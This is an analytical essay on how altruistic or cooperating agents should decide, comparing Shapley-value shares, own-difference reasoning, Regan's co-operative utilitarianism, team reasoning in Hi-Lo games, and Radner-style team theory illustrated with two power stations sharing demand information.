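Sempere wants agents to use the Shapley value to decide what to do, as well as to divide the credit afterwards. In his main example, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. Project P needs $2,000 and is worth 15. Projects Q and R need $1,000 each and are worth 10 each. If both donors give to P, each has an own difference of 15, but the total, G, is only 15. If Alice funds Q and Bob funds R, each has an own difference of 10, and G is 20. Sempere concludes that donors who maximise their own difference will choose P. The Shapley value favours Q and R, because each donor's share would be 10 from a separate project and 7.5 from P.

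His conclusion about own difference is too quick. Alice cannot choose between the 15 and the 10, because Bob's choice determines which is available. If she gives to P, G is 15 if Bob does the same and 10 if he funds R. If she gives to Q, G is 10 if Bob gives to P, which is left unfinished, and 20 if he funds R. She should therefore give to P only if she thinks Bob is more than 2/3 likely to do so. The real problem is that two donors who each expect the other to back P will both back it, and neither can then raise G alone.

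The gap is wider in an example from Sempere. Twenty people can either work together on a project worth 100, which fails if any of them is missing, or each do something worth 10 alone, for a total of 200. But once all twenty have joined the project, anyone who leaves destroys 100 to gain 10. Someone who counts their share compares 100/20 = 5 with 10 and works alone. If all twenty do this, they achieve the higher total.

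*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* responds to a similar case, in which four people could save a hundred lives together or fifty each alone. It argues that someone who considers only the difference they make will go to the joint rescue only if the other three will go there whatever happens, and that joining is then right. This is true of each person individually. But if all four correctly expect the others to go, they will save a hundred lives together when they could have saved two hundred by working alone.

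Counting shares works in these examples because every contributor is necessary and all of them give up the same amount. When n agents each give up c to produce V, the test V/n > c is the same as V > nc, so an agent that compares its share with what it gives up is also comparing the whole result with everything the group gives up. The Second Rescue Mission is different because only one of the four rescuers has anything to give up.

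Sempere also offers an informal proof that agents who each maximise their share per dollar will maximise the total per dollar. In it, he treats every dollar as an agent and funds the projects with the highest share per dollar first. But a dollar's share is the average of what it would add across all the orders in which the dollars might have arrived, so it can be high even when the last dollar added nothing.

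David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (2023) applied Sempere's idea to donors. He argued that effective altruists count only what would not have happened without them, and so treat other funders as people to manoeuvre into paying. For example, GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had examined whether its grants would lead the Global Fund, a large international funder of malaria programmes, to spend less, and did not count money that merely replaced the Fund's. Manheim thought funders with similar goals should try to maximise the good they do together, and at first called the Shapley value the indisputably correct way to think about such cases.

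In Manheim's example, three teams work on a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. If a team counts only the cases where it succeeds and both others fail, its share is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the vaccine's value. The three shares add up to 37.5%, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. He says all three teams will give up if a vaccine is worth three times what one team costs.

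The three teams would be wrong to all give up, since one team working alone would return 1.5 times its cost. But they would also all give up if they went by their shares. Each team's Shapley value is 87.5%/3, or about 29% of the vaccine's value, which is 0.875 times the team's cost. They need one team to go ahead, and they can't tell which one from either number.

### The third contributor

In the three-agent example, going by share leads to the opposite mistake. If two agents are already contributing and the third joins them, its share of the result is 8/3. That exceeds its cost of 2, so it joins, and G falls from 4 to 2. The third agent still joins if the costs are subtracted first, because its share of the remaining 2 is 2/3 and it would get zero for staying out.

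A commenter under Manheim's post, tobycrisford, made the same objection with the same two numbers. A working vaccine is worth 8, and each attempt costs 2 and has an independent 1/2 chance of success. One attempt yields 4 − 2 = 2 on average, two yield 6 − 4 = 2, and three yield 7 − 6 = 1, so either one or two teams should try. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, corrected tobycrisford's use of the Shapley formula and found that, with three teams able to try, each has a share of 1/3 after costs. The objection still holds after the correction, since all three teams join when their shares are positive.

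Grilo answered that a positive share only means that trying is better than doing nothing, and that agents should look for the use of their money with the highest share per dollar. For joining, that ratio is 7/6. This answer helps if there is a better use for the money. But if the cost of 2 already stands for the best alternative use, a ratio of 7/6 still favours joining, even though the third attempt lowers the total.

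A share is an average of contributions, and like the averages that Côté and Steuwer criticise, it doesn't show what the next contribution will add. Returns diminish in the first table of the example, where successive contributors add 5, 3 and 1 at a cost of 2 each. The third agent would count its share as 9/3 = 3 and join, and G would drop from 4 to 3. The share is guaranteed to equal the difference the agent itself makes only when contributions add up.

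Going by shares does have one advantage in the threshold example. All three agents contribute even if they expect little of one another, so G is 2 instead of staying at 0.

Shares can also mislead an agent when the other agents have already decided. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, quotes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P, Alice can complete it and produce 15, or fund Q and produce 10. Her share of P would be only 7.5, so if she simply compares shares, she funds Q and the outcome is worse. Ord suggests using shares only among agents whose decisions are still open, and treating settled decisions as part of the environment.

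Sempere replies that anyone who knew Ord reasoned like this could draw Ord's money to a pet project by paying into it first. The worry is sensible when dealing with strangers, but it doesn't apply among agents who share G, since none of them would want to draw money towards a worse project. Sempere treats some choices as settled when he discusses a third case of Parfit's, in which five people stand on a platform that needs four. If all five saw the emergency at once, he gives each of them a fifth of the credit. If four were there first and the fifth joined later, he gives the four a quarter each and the latecomer nothing.

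He also argues that the Shapley value gets Parfit's first two rescue cases right if the calculation includes the rescuer's alternative. For the First Rescue Mission, he gives every group of four a value of 100 and every smaller group that includes her a value of 10. The value for all five is 110 if she goes elsewhere and 100 if she stays. Her contributions to groups of zero, one, two, three and four others are 10, 10, 10, 100 and either 10 or 0, so her share, which is their average, is 28 if she leaves and 26 if she stays. In the Second Rescue Mission, her share by the same method is 62.5 if she joins and 50 if she leaves.

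Both answers are correct, but only the total for the whole group depends on what she does in each calculation. Because that total enters each agent's Shapley value with a weight of 1/n, her share goes up exactly when G does. The gap of 2 between 28 and 26 is her own difference of ten lives divided by five. On this method the third agent in the threshold example would stay out too, because the total is 4 without its contribution and 2 with it. Using shares this way takes more arithmetic but ranks an agent's acts in the same order as own difference.

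Another commenter on Manheim's post, MichaelStJules, raised the resulting dilemma. If each agent maximises its own share, the group can predictably end up with less than it could have had. If they all maximise the sum of the shares, they are maximising the total, so they don't need to calculate the shares. Manheim conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool, and added that advice to "just model counterfactuals better" amounts to telling people to get the right answer without explaining how they should cooperate.

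### Credit, bargaining and acting as one

One defence of shares is to count agents who can coordinate as a single agent. Grilo notes that when only one agent's decision is open, its Shapley value equals its own difference, so someone who counts the agents correctly can use Shapley values to handle the First Rescue Mission correctly. Tobycrisford replies that own difference also works for someone who gets the probabilities of the others' choices right. If the three agents count as one, that agent compares values of 0, 4 and 2, and has two of its members contribute. The group then reaches the right answer by choosing a plan together, and doesn't need to divide the result before acting.

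Dividing the result does matter when the parties want different things. With two parties, the Shapley value gives A

v(A) + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B)],

which is what A could achieve alone plus half the gain from cooperating. Sempere applies this to a case that GiveWell described in 2014. A donor planned to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI should receive about $6 million in all, and the donor thought $8 million. If GiveWell allowed for the gift and recommended that much less itself, SCI would still end up with $6 million. If the donor kept quiet until the end of the season, it would get $7 million. Sempere proposes that they split the gain, which, if the donor had no good use for the money without GiveWell's research, means half a million more for SCI and half a million for a charity that GiveWell preferred. Agents who share G would have nothing to split.

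Shares have long been used in other problems of division. Malawski's *Wartość Shapleya* reviews their use in allocating joint costs and measuring the power of voters in a committee. For groups with a common aim, the EA Forum's *Shapley values* page recommends them to keep several organisations from each reporting the same lives saved.

MichaelStJules suggests that shares can also be used to judge track records. Sempere points out that if Newton had never lived, Leibniz would still have invented calculus, and vice versa, so neither man's existence made a difference to whether it was invented. Someone choosing a mathematician for the next problem would be wrong to conclude that neither had achieved anything. Giving each man a share of one half at least shows that both could do the work.

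Even for giving credit, shares depend on who counts as an agent. In another of Sempere's examples, a government vaccinates three million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that lead to 500,000 more vaccinations. If the government is one agent, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations at $0.40 each. If the government consists of ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000 at $2.20 each, although the reminders have the same effect. Agents can exploit this by splitting. Two necessary partners each get half of a result, but if one of them splits into two necessary parts, those parts together get two thirds.

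Shares also don't track effort. In an example of Sempere's, Peter hears of a project that needs $1,000 and a hundred hours of work. He phones Anna, who supplies all of it. Pamela also phones Anna about a project like this, but then pays half the money and does half the work. Peter and Pamela get the same share, because neither project would have happened without the call. Sempere doubts that shares are subtle enough for assigning praise and blame. An organisation that paid its members by share would reward them for being hard to replace, and they could make themselves harder to replace by withholding what they know.

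## Doing one's part in the best joint plan

An agent can look for the best plan for the group and do its part in it, instead of working out what its own act will change. The main argument for this is that each person can choose the best act given what the others do, and the group can still get a worse result than it could have. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagines two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and can't influence each other. If both push, the outcome is worth 10. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one pushes, it is worth 0.

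If neither pushes, their plan is person-by-person optimal but not team-optimal, as it is when none of the three agents contributes. Both pushing is also person-by-person optimal. An instruction to do whatever has the best results, given how others act, therefore allows either outcome and doesn't favour the better one. Regan thinks the same problem arises in voting, paying taxes and saving resources during a shortage.

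Regan thinks Whiff and Poof should both push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie said roughly the same about a similar case, where he expected rational people of goodwill who know that they are on the same side to go for the highest result. But Regan points out that the instruction doesn't imply that both should push. If Poof fails to push for any reason, Whiff follows the instruction by not pushing either.

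### Why a better rule about acts won't help

Another rule would be to push the button regardless of what the other person does. This works if both follow it. But if only Whiff pushes, G is 0, and it would have been 6 if he hadn't pushed.

Regan wanted a theory that works for any number of followers. He calls a theory adaptable if the people who follow it, however many they are, always produce the best result they could produce together, given what everyone else does. He then proves that no theory can be adaptable if it only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden ones. The proof supposes that there is such a theory and derives a contradiction:

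1. Suppose Poof doesn't push. Anyone who follows an adaptable theory must do the best he can given what others do, so the theory permits Whiff only one act, which is not pushing.
2. By the same reasoning, if Whiff doesn't push, the theory permits Poof only to leave his button alone.
3. So if neither pushes, both have followed the theory. But G is then 6 and they could have had 10, so the theory isn't adaptable after all.

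The proof applies to any theory that Whiff and Poof can follow just by pushing or not pushing. It doesn't apply to a theory that requires something more, and Regan gives a silly example in which each person must push if the other pushes, and otherwise must not push while thinking of a higher number than the other is thinking of. Two people can't each think of the higher number, so they can both follow this rule only if they both push. Regan's serious proposal also requires more than an act, but it adds a way of deciding.

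### Co-operative utilitarianism

Regan calls his theory co-operative utilitarianism. Each agent should co-operate "with whoever else is co-operating" to get the best result possible given how everyone else behaves. The agent does this in five steps:

1. Be willing to take part in a joint effort.
2. Work out which of the others are willing, understand the situation and can recognise the other co-operators.
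3. Find out what everyone else will do, or how they would react.
4. Find the best plan for the co-operators, given what the outsiders will do.
5. Do one's own part in that plan.

If Whiff and Poof are both willing and recognise this in each other, their best plan is to push their buttons. If Poof is unwilling and won't push, Whiff is a group of one, and his best plan is not to push. In the three-agent example, if one agent refuses to contribute, the other two form the group and both contribute, so G is 4. If the outsider will contribute anyway, only one of the two should contribute. If only one agent is willing, that agent stays out. Regan quotes Colin Strang's remark that when a lifeboat needs two people to launch it, a lone volunteer can only stand and wait.

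Most of the difficulty is in the second step. To count as a co-operator, Whiff must judge Poof correctly, and Poof must judge Whiff correctly. If each could properly conclude that the other was unwilling, neither would push his button and the original failure would return. Regan thinks it is enough for each to know the situation and the other's willingness. On his account, they don't need an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs, but any they do hold must be true. This describes successful co-operation but doesn't fully explain how two people achieve it.

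In *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, Portmore (2013) agrees with Regan that a theory about acts alone isn't enough. In Portmore's version of the case, Coop wants to co-operate and Uncoop doesn't. A letter C appears on the forehead of anyone who wants to co-operate, and Coop pushes only if he sees one on Uncoop. Uncoop has no C, so Coop won't push, and Uncoop does best by not pushing either. But Uncoop could have got 10 by coming to want their co-operation and then pushing. Pushing on an officer's orders wouldn't have worked, because no C would have appeared.

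However, Portmore rejects Regan's solution for two reasons. It requires people to form true beliefs about who is willing, and some, such as an infant who is able to push a button, can't. It also requires them to use the procedure whatever the consequences. Regan had imagined a mad telepath who would blow up Macy's department store if an agent decided in this way, and he accepted that the theory still requires the agent to use the procedure.

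These objections are serious for a theory of what everyone morally ought to do, but less serious for agents choosing a method. An infant can't calculate expected differences either. Agents who care about G can count the effort of deciding as part of G and use a simpler method when that effort is high.

Portmore thinks people should first have the attitudes they have good reason to have, and then do whatever would be best given those attitudes. Uncoop should want to co-operate. If Uncoop did, the letter would appear, Coop would push, and Uncoop should then push too. But this solution depends on the letter. If Whiff and Poof both want to co-operate but neither can see that the other does, each still does best by not pushing when the other doesn't push.

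### Could they just predict each other?

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit called it a mistake to ignore the effects of what people do together. Four years later, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) decided that he had been wrong, and that nobody ever needs to appeal to those effects.

He distinguishes what would be right if an agent knew all the facts from what is right on the evidence. If neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, he says that each acted rightly, given all the facts, and that together they acted wrongly. This is no more contradictory than saying that several people are each weak but strong together. Parfit says that a single sentence about what "we" should do replaces the second half of Regan's book.

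But people have to act on the evidence, and Parfit thinks the case is easy when they do. Whiff should predict what Poof will do. The best outcome stands out, so each can expect the other to aim for it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option salient. For example, two people who have to name the same side of a coin will usually both say heads. Even if Whiff thinks Poof is equally likely to push or not, he should push, since a half chance of 10 is better than a half chance of 6.

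This is good advice for two people with buttons, but the prediction comes from what catches people's attention, not from the goal they share. Parfit admits that the method can fail if nothing is salient, or if different things seem salient to different people. The language models that gave opposite meanings to the same light failed in the second way. The method can also fail if a joker persuades each person that the other won't push, though the joker would fool Regan's co-operators too. Parfit replies that no other method would do better overall. Whether he is right depends on how often agents can find better evidence about each other than what happens to stand out.

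### Hi-Lo

Game theorists study a simpler version of the problem, called Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose High or Low. In Hayward's *Doing Our “Best”?*, G is 20 if both choose High, 10 if both choose Low, and 0 if they choose differently.

*Theories of Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) explains why standard game theory can't derive the seemingly obvious choice of High. The theory assumes that each player does whatever has the highest expected payoff given her beliefs, and that both know this about each other. So a player should choose High if she thinks the other is more than 1/3 likely to choose it, and Low if she thinks the chance is lower. But these assumptions don't imply that the chance is more than 1/3. To work out the chance, she needs to know what the other player expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end. If both expect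 Low, both choose Low, and their expectations are correct.

In experiments almost everyone chooses High. This is easy to explain if people are slightly irrational and drawn to the higher payoff, but Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory to need irrationality to explain success in such a simple game.

One could instead follow Parfit and assume that the other player has an even chance of choosing High, which gives High an expected value of 10 and Low an expected value of 5. Hayward reports an objection from game theorists that this reasoning undermines itself, because each player starts with that assumption and ends by concluding that the other is certain to choose High. The objection shows that two players who fully understand each other can't both hold that assumption, but a player who doesn't know how the other reasons can still start from it.

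Agents who come to share an objective may still face a Hi-Lo problem. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both co-operate than if both defect. Gold and Sugden give an example in which the players get 8 each if both co-operate and 6 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both players instead care only about the average payoff, G is 8 when both co-operate, 6 when both defect and 5 when only one does. Neither player has a reason to free-ride any more, but they are now playing a form of Hi-Lo, and standard theory still doesn't imply that they should co-operate.

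### Asking what we should do

Gold and Sugden think that standard theory starts from the wrong question. Each player asks "What should I do?", and the answer depends on the other player. If she asks "What should we do?", the answer is that both should choose High, and her own part in that is High. They write out this way of thinking, team reasoning, as an argument with four premises. With G as the objective and S as the group, it goes:

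1. I am a member of S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that every member identifies with S.
3. It is common knowledge in S that every member wants G to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in S that one joint plan, A, gives a higher G than any other.

Therefore, I should do my part in A.

Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The first premise specifies who is in the group. If the group contains only the person reasoning, the argument becomes ordinary individual choice, so Gold and Sugden regard individual reasoning as a special case of team reasoning.

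The second premise is the most important. Someone identifies with a group if they think of it as a single agent pursuing a single objective. Two people can want the same thing without identifying with a group, as Whiff and Poof do when each treats the other's choice as part of his circumstances. Agents who share an objective therefore satisfy the third premise but may not satisfy the second.

The fourth premise picks out the plan by comparing whole plans, so nobody has to predict what anyone else will do before making the comparison. The argument therefore avoids the endless series of expectations in Hi-Lo. Its conclusion is "choose High", without the condition "if you expect the other player to".

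Under these premises, a member can rely on the others to do their parts if they are rational, even though High is worth nothing if the other player chooses Low. Whenever the argument leads her to do her part, it leads them to do theirs, and everyone knows this. This leaves open the case where she doesn't know that the second premise is true.

### Bacharach and Sugden

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden each developed a theory of team reasoning. Gold and Sugden compare the two theories, whose differences matter most when some people may not be thinking as members of the group.

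Bacharach thinks that whether people see a problem as "ours" depends on how the situation strikes them, not on a choice, much as the same drawing can look like a duck or a rabbit. They are more likely to see it that way when they could end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than one they could reach together. Hi-Lo usually has this effect, but the Prisoner's Dilemma has it less reliably, because a player may instead notice that the other could double-cross her.

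Sugden treats team reasoning as a commitment, and compares it to a treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. A person can make the commitment alone, but it does not affect what she does until she has reason to believe that the others have made it too. Past behaviour can give her that reason. If people in a town generally give directions to strangers, someone who lives there may conclude that the others are following the same reasoning.

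Bacharach and Sugden also disagree about what it means to have the group's goal. A team reasoner in Bacharach's theory wants the group to do well and will act for it even when she doubts that the others will. In Sugden's theory, she accepts the goal as the group's and is ready to do her part, but she needn't want to pursue it if the others don't do theirs. In some Prisoner's Dilemmas, one player's co-operation raises the average payoff even if the other defects. Bacharach's player would co-operate in such a game even if she were almost certain that the other would defect, but Sugden's player would not.

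Much of this disagreement disappears for agents who already share G, because they want G to be high whatever the others do, and nobody can take advantage of them. An agent who lacks Sugden's assurance must still act, and the sensible choice is the act with the highest expected G.

### When the other may not take part

Bacharach's theory directly allows for doubt about whether the other player thinks as a member of the group. Suppose each player has a probability ω of doing so, independently of the other. The team reasoner looks for the plan that gives the highest expected G if only the players who think this way follow it. Gold and Sugden give the formula for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it also applies to Whiff and Poof.

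Suppose that anyone who isn't a team reasoner leaves his button alone. If the plan is for team reasoners to push, both push with probability ω², exactly one pushes with probability 2ω(1 − ω), and neither pushes with probability (1 − ω)². The expected value is therefore

10ω² + 0 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)².

If the plan is for nobody to push, G is 6 for certain. Pushing is the better plan when ω is above 3/4. When ω is 0.9, pushing gives 8.16, and when ω is 0.5, it gives only 4.

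The formula is the right way to evaluate a plan for both players, even though a team reasoner knows that she is one and the formula includes cases in which she isn't. If she leaves those cases out, she compares 10ω with 6 and pushes when ω is above 0.6. This ignores the cases in which the other player follows the plan alone and brings G down to 0. If ω is 0.7 and every team reasoner pushes, the average G is 5.44, which is lower than if nobody ever pushed.

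### Altruists who fail together

The problem gets harder when success takes many people. Hayward tells the story of Henry, who wants to do as much good as he can and thinks of working for political reform. An organisation called Doing the Best We Can advises him to earn money and give it to effective charities instead, because reform, though extremely valuable, needs a great many people and probably won't get them. Henry then realises that many of his equally committed friends have had the same advice. They would have had a good chance of succeeding if they had all gone into politics, so the advice was correct for each of them partly because the others took it.

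Hayward doesn't think the organisation can avoid this problem by giving Henry and his friends different advice. They are rational and will follow advice only if they can see that it is right. If each of them has most reason to give to charity, telling them otherwise won't change their minds. Hayward also argues that assuming the others are equally likely to choose either option leads to the better outcome in Hi-Lo but the worse one here, where it implies that too few will probably choose politics.

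That last claim depends on what an even chance means. Suppose there are 100 altruists, reform needs 70 of them, and each one's donations are worth 1. The best plan includes reform if reform is worth more than 70. If Henry thinks that each of the other 99 is in effect tossing a coin, the chance that exactly 69 of them choose politics is about 1 in 31,000, so he should join only if reform is worth more than about 31,000. But he could be just as ignorant and instead think that every number of recruits from 0 to 99 is equally likely. The chance is then 1 in 100, and he should join if reform is worth more than 100. Henry's threshold can therefore be far above the group's or only slightly above it, depending on which assumption he makes, and he can't choose between the assumptions on the basis of his altruism.

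If they reasoned as a team, all of them would go into politics, or as many as reform needs. Hayward objects that this only moves the problem to the choice of how to reason. Henry does best to reason as a member of the team if enough of his friends do so too, and otherwise to give to charity. If each of them waits to find out how the others reason, they are playing Hi-Lo again.

Regan and Bacharach partly answer this, because neither tells Henry to go into politics regardless. Regan's co-operator first finds out who is willing, and Bacharach's team reasoner uses a probability. But both methods need information about how other people reason. The friends could get it by meeting and asking who would join if enough of the others did. If they can't meet, each has to rely on the available evidence and may reasonably conclude that too few will join.

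### Several equally good plans

The argument for team reasoning has a further gap, because its fourth premise requires a single best plan. Gold and Sugden say they will not address what a team reasoner should do when there isn't one. The three-agent example has three best plans, one for each choice of who stays out, so all three agents can ask what "we" should do and still not know whether to contribute.

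Hayward notes that when two plans are equally good, an outside adviser who names one gives everyone in the group a reason to follow it, because each can now expect the others to. An agreed ordering of the agents also works, such as a rule that the two with the lowest numbers contribute.

Without such help, it can be better to aim for a plan that isn't the best. Parfit describes a rescue in which two people each choose A, B or C and save nobody unless they choose the same. Matching on A saves nine people, while matching on B or C saves ten. If each picked B or C at random, they would match half the time and save five people on average. A stands out because it is the only option that doesn't save the same number as another, so they can both choose it and save nine.

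In the three-agent example, the plan that stands out in this way is for everyone to contribute, which gives a G of 2. Suppose instead that each agent independently picks one of the three best plans at random, each of which would give 4, and does its part in it. Each agent then contributes with probability 2/3, and the expected G is 52/27, or about 1.93, which is slightly worse than if everyone contributes.

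Doubt about who will take part can also break the tie. Suppose each agent is a team reasoner with probability ω, and anyone who isn't does not contribute. The table gives the expected G when the group asks two particular agents to contribute and when it asks all three. Asking nobody gives 0.

| Chance that each agent takes part (ω) | Ask two | Ask all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | -0.48 | -0.07 |
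| 0.6 | 0.48 | 1.58 |
| 0.8 | 1.92 | 2.37 |
| 0.9 | 2.88 | 2.38 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |

When ω is between about 0.32 and 0.85, the best plan is to ask all three agents, because the third is a useful reserve. There is only one such plan, so no agent has to guess which plan the others have in mind. The tie returns only when the agents are reliable enough that the reserve isn't worth having.

### When a group counts as one agent

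Team reasoners think of their group as a single agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ask when an observer would be right to do the same. They build one model of the separate agents and a simpler one in which a single decision-maker chooses everyone's actions. The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model correctly predicts what the group does, including after changes such as new payoffs.

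Two agents with the same objective can fail this test. In Jørgensen and colleagues' example, each agent chooses 0 or 1. G is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 otherwise, so this is another Hi-Lo game. If each agent does the best it can given the other's choice, they can settle on either matching pair. A single agent in charge of both choices would always pick the pair worth 2. The two models make different predictions, so the two agents don't form a collective agent.

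The result changes if each agent chooses as though it were moving first and the other would adapt. Each then compares a value of 2 with a value of 1 and chooses action 1, and the single-agent model is correct. Neither agent is waiting for the other, but each gets the response it expected. If both matching pairs were worth 2, however, the agents could still choose differently, each expecting the other to follow.

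A group can also pass the test without a shared objective. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for a simple learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic tries to predict the reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part has the reward as its objective, but together they behave like one agent that maximises it.

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who had different preferences about pollution. They changed these preferences and tested how well a model that treated each country as one agent predicted the new pollution levels. When each country followed its median voter, the model's errors were 89% smaller than those from assuming that nothing would change. They were 95% smaller under a voting scheme with payments that gave citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly.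 When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the errors were 9% larger. The citizens were the same in all three cases, so whether a country behaved like one agent depended on how it turned their preferences into a decision.

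## Fixing decision rules in advance when each member knows something different

In most of the examples so far, the agents knew the same facts and were unsure only about one another's choices. Members of an organisation usually also know different facts. The theory of teams deals with this situation. Marschak founded it, and Radner proved its central theorem in 1962. The members share a common payoff and the same prior beliefs, so before anyone observes anything, they all give the same probability to each way the world might be. Each member then sees something different and has to act on it.

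Such a team agrees beforehand on a decision rule for each member, which specifies an action for everything that member might see. "Close the valve if the pressure passes 40" is a rule of this kind. The team needs rules rather than a list of actions because the best actions depend on facts that nobody has seen yet.

### The team's problem

Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, writes the problem out in full. Let s be a possible state of the world, p(s) its probability, yi(s) what member i observes in that state, and di the member's rule. The value of G now depends on the state as well as on the actions, and the team chooses the rules d1, ..., dn that maximise

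Σ p(s) × G(s, d1(y1(s)), ..., dn(yn(s))),

summed over every state s. The two standards for joint plans carry over, with rules in place of actions and expected G in place of G. So a list of rules is person-by-person optimal if no member can raise expected G by changing only its own rule.

A member can check the person-by-person condition separately for each observation it might make. Given that observation and the others' rules, the act its rule prescribes must have the highest expected G. This is the same calculation as for expected own difference, except that the member can now work out what the others will probably do from the common prior and their rules.

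This advantage depends on substantial assumptions. Varaiya notes that the theory can't represent members who start with different expectations. It also assumes that someone chooses all the rules together before anyone acts, so ties between the best plans cause no problems. The three agents in the threshold example could adopt the rule that the third one stays out, whereas people who use team reasoning separately may each choose a different best plan.

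### Two power stations

Suppose two engineers run a power station each. Demand has changed by x1 in the north and x2 in the south, and each engineer sees only the change in their own region. They choose how much to change their output, a1 and a2, and the team wants to keep this loss low:

(a1 + a2 − x1 − x2)² + a1² + a2².

The first term is the penalty for a mismatch between total output and total demand, and the other two are the costs of changing output. G is the negative of the loss. The changes in demand are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so the expected loss is 2 if neither engineer does anything.

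The northern engineer knows x1 but can't predict x2. If the southern engineer's output change also averages zero, the part of the expected loss that depends on a1 is

(a1 − x1)² + a1²,

which is lowest when a1 = x1/2. The same reasoning gives a2 = x2/2. These rules leave half of the total change in demand unmet, which contributes 1/2 to the expected loss, and the two output changes contribute another 1/2. The expected loss is therefore 1.

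If the engineers could pool what they know, each would choose (x1 + x2)/3 and the expected loss would fall to 2/3. If each instead makes a best guess at this ideal action without seeing the other region, the expected loss is 10/9, which is worse than 1. The northern engineer's best guess is x1/3, since x2 is zero on average. But the northern station has to do more than its part in the pooled plan, because the other station can no longer help respond to a rise in northern demand. Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, make the general point that separate best guesses usually don't minimise a team's loss when the members' errors interact.

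### When both see the same thing

Now suppose demand changes by the same amount x in both regions, and both engineers know this. The total change is 2x. An engineer who acts as if the other station didn't exist minimises (a − 2x)² + a² and picks a = x. If both do this, they meet demand exactly, but the loss is 2x² because they have changed output too much. The loss would also be 2x² if one of them picked x and the other did nothing, so the second engineer's change does not reduce the loss.

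An engineer who allows for the other picks 2x/3. This is the best reply when the other also picks 2x/3, and the loss is 4x²/3.

Both engineers in the first case had the right objective and the right facts, but they treated a common task as an individual one. This mistake does more harm as the team grows. Suppose n stations face a total change of t. The best plan is for each to contribute t/(n + 1), for a loss of t²/(n + 1). If each station acts as if it were alone, it contributes t/2. With three stations, the loss is then t², the same as if nobody had acted, and with four it is 2t².

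When x1 and x2 were independent, by contrast, an engineer could act as if alone without doing harm. That engineer would still have picked x1/2, because the other's response was unrelated to anything this engineer could see. Acting as if alone does harm when the engineers' information overlaps. The table gives the expected loss at different correlations between x1 and x2, which follow a joint bell curve with variance 1 each.

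| Correlation between x1 and x2 | Nobody acts | Each acts as if alone | Best separate rules | Pooled information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.31 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

With correlation r, an engineer acting as if alone multiplies their reading by (1 + r)/2, while the best rule multiplies it by (1 + r)/(2 + r). The more the engineers' information overlaps, the more each needs to reduce their response relative to what they would do alone, and the less they gain by exchanging readings.

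### What information is worth to a team

When the changes in demand are independent, pooling the readings saves 1/3, so the engineers should pool them only if doing so costs less than that. Collecting readings also takes time, and old readings are less useful. Moeller and Krishnamachari compare a fresh reading of one's own surroundings with an older picture of the whole network. They assume that the best prediction of a current value is the value from τ seconds ago multiplied by e^(−τ/T), where T measures how slowly conditions change. By their formula, the engineers do better with the old joint picture only while it is less than about 0.14T old. After that, each should use only their own fresh reading. (An engineer who could keep the fresh reading and add the old picture would do at least as well as with either alone.)

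How far a member should look also depends on its task. Moeller and Krishnamachari simulated 64 agents in a ring, where readings from further away took longer to arrive. When an agent's best action depended almost entirely on nearby conditions, it did best by looking one step in each direction. Making distant conditions matter more, without changing the network, raised the best distance to five steps.

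*Team Problems and Stochastic Programming* (Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin, 2025) treats each member's ignorance as a constraint, like a limited budget. It proves that in a broad class of convex team problems this constraint has a "shadow price", which measures how much the team would gain if it could relax the constraint slightly. In the example with independent demands, the northern engineer's shadow price is x2, the change in southern demand, which the northern engineer can't see. If southern demand has risen by 2, each small extra unit of northern output would lower the loss by about 2.

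### When it is enough to check one rule at a time

The engineers found their rules by each making a best reply to the other. In the three-agent example, the same procedure could leave everyone at zero. Radner's theorem gives conditions under which this can't happen. Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, state it for teams in which no member's act affects what another member sees. The rules are team-optimal if:

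- the loss is convex in the members' actions, so that averaging two joint plans never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses;
- the loss is differentiable, meaning it has no jumps or sharp corners;
- the expected loss has a lower limit and stays finite when the rules change slightly;
- no member can lower the expected loss by slightly changing its act, given what it has seen.

A smooth convex loss is shaped like a bowl. At any point other than the bottom, it slopes in at least one member's direction, so that member can improve the result alone. Later work by Krainak and colleagues relaxed the finiteness condition, which had ruled out some applications. When the loss is quadratic and the unknowns have a joint normal distribution, the best rules are also linear, so each member multiplies its reading by a fixed number and perhaps adds a constant.

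In the three-agent example, G is not concave. G is 0 if nobody contributes and 4 if two agents do, so the average is 2. But if half-contributions were possible, the average of the two plans would have two agents contributing half each, which would use up 2 without reaching the threshold and give a G of −2. Randomising doesn't help either, since expected G is 0 if the two agents each contribute with probability 1/2. The agents can therefore get stuck at a G of 0 even though they all know everything.

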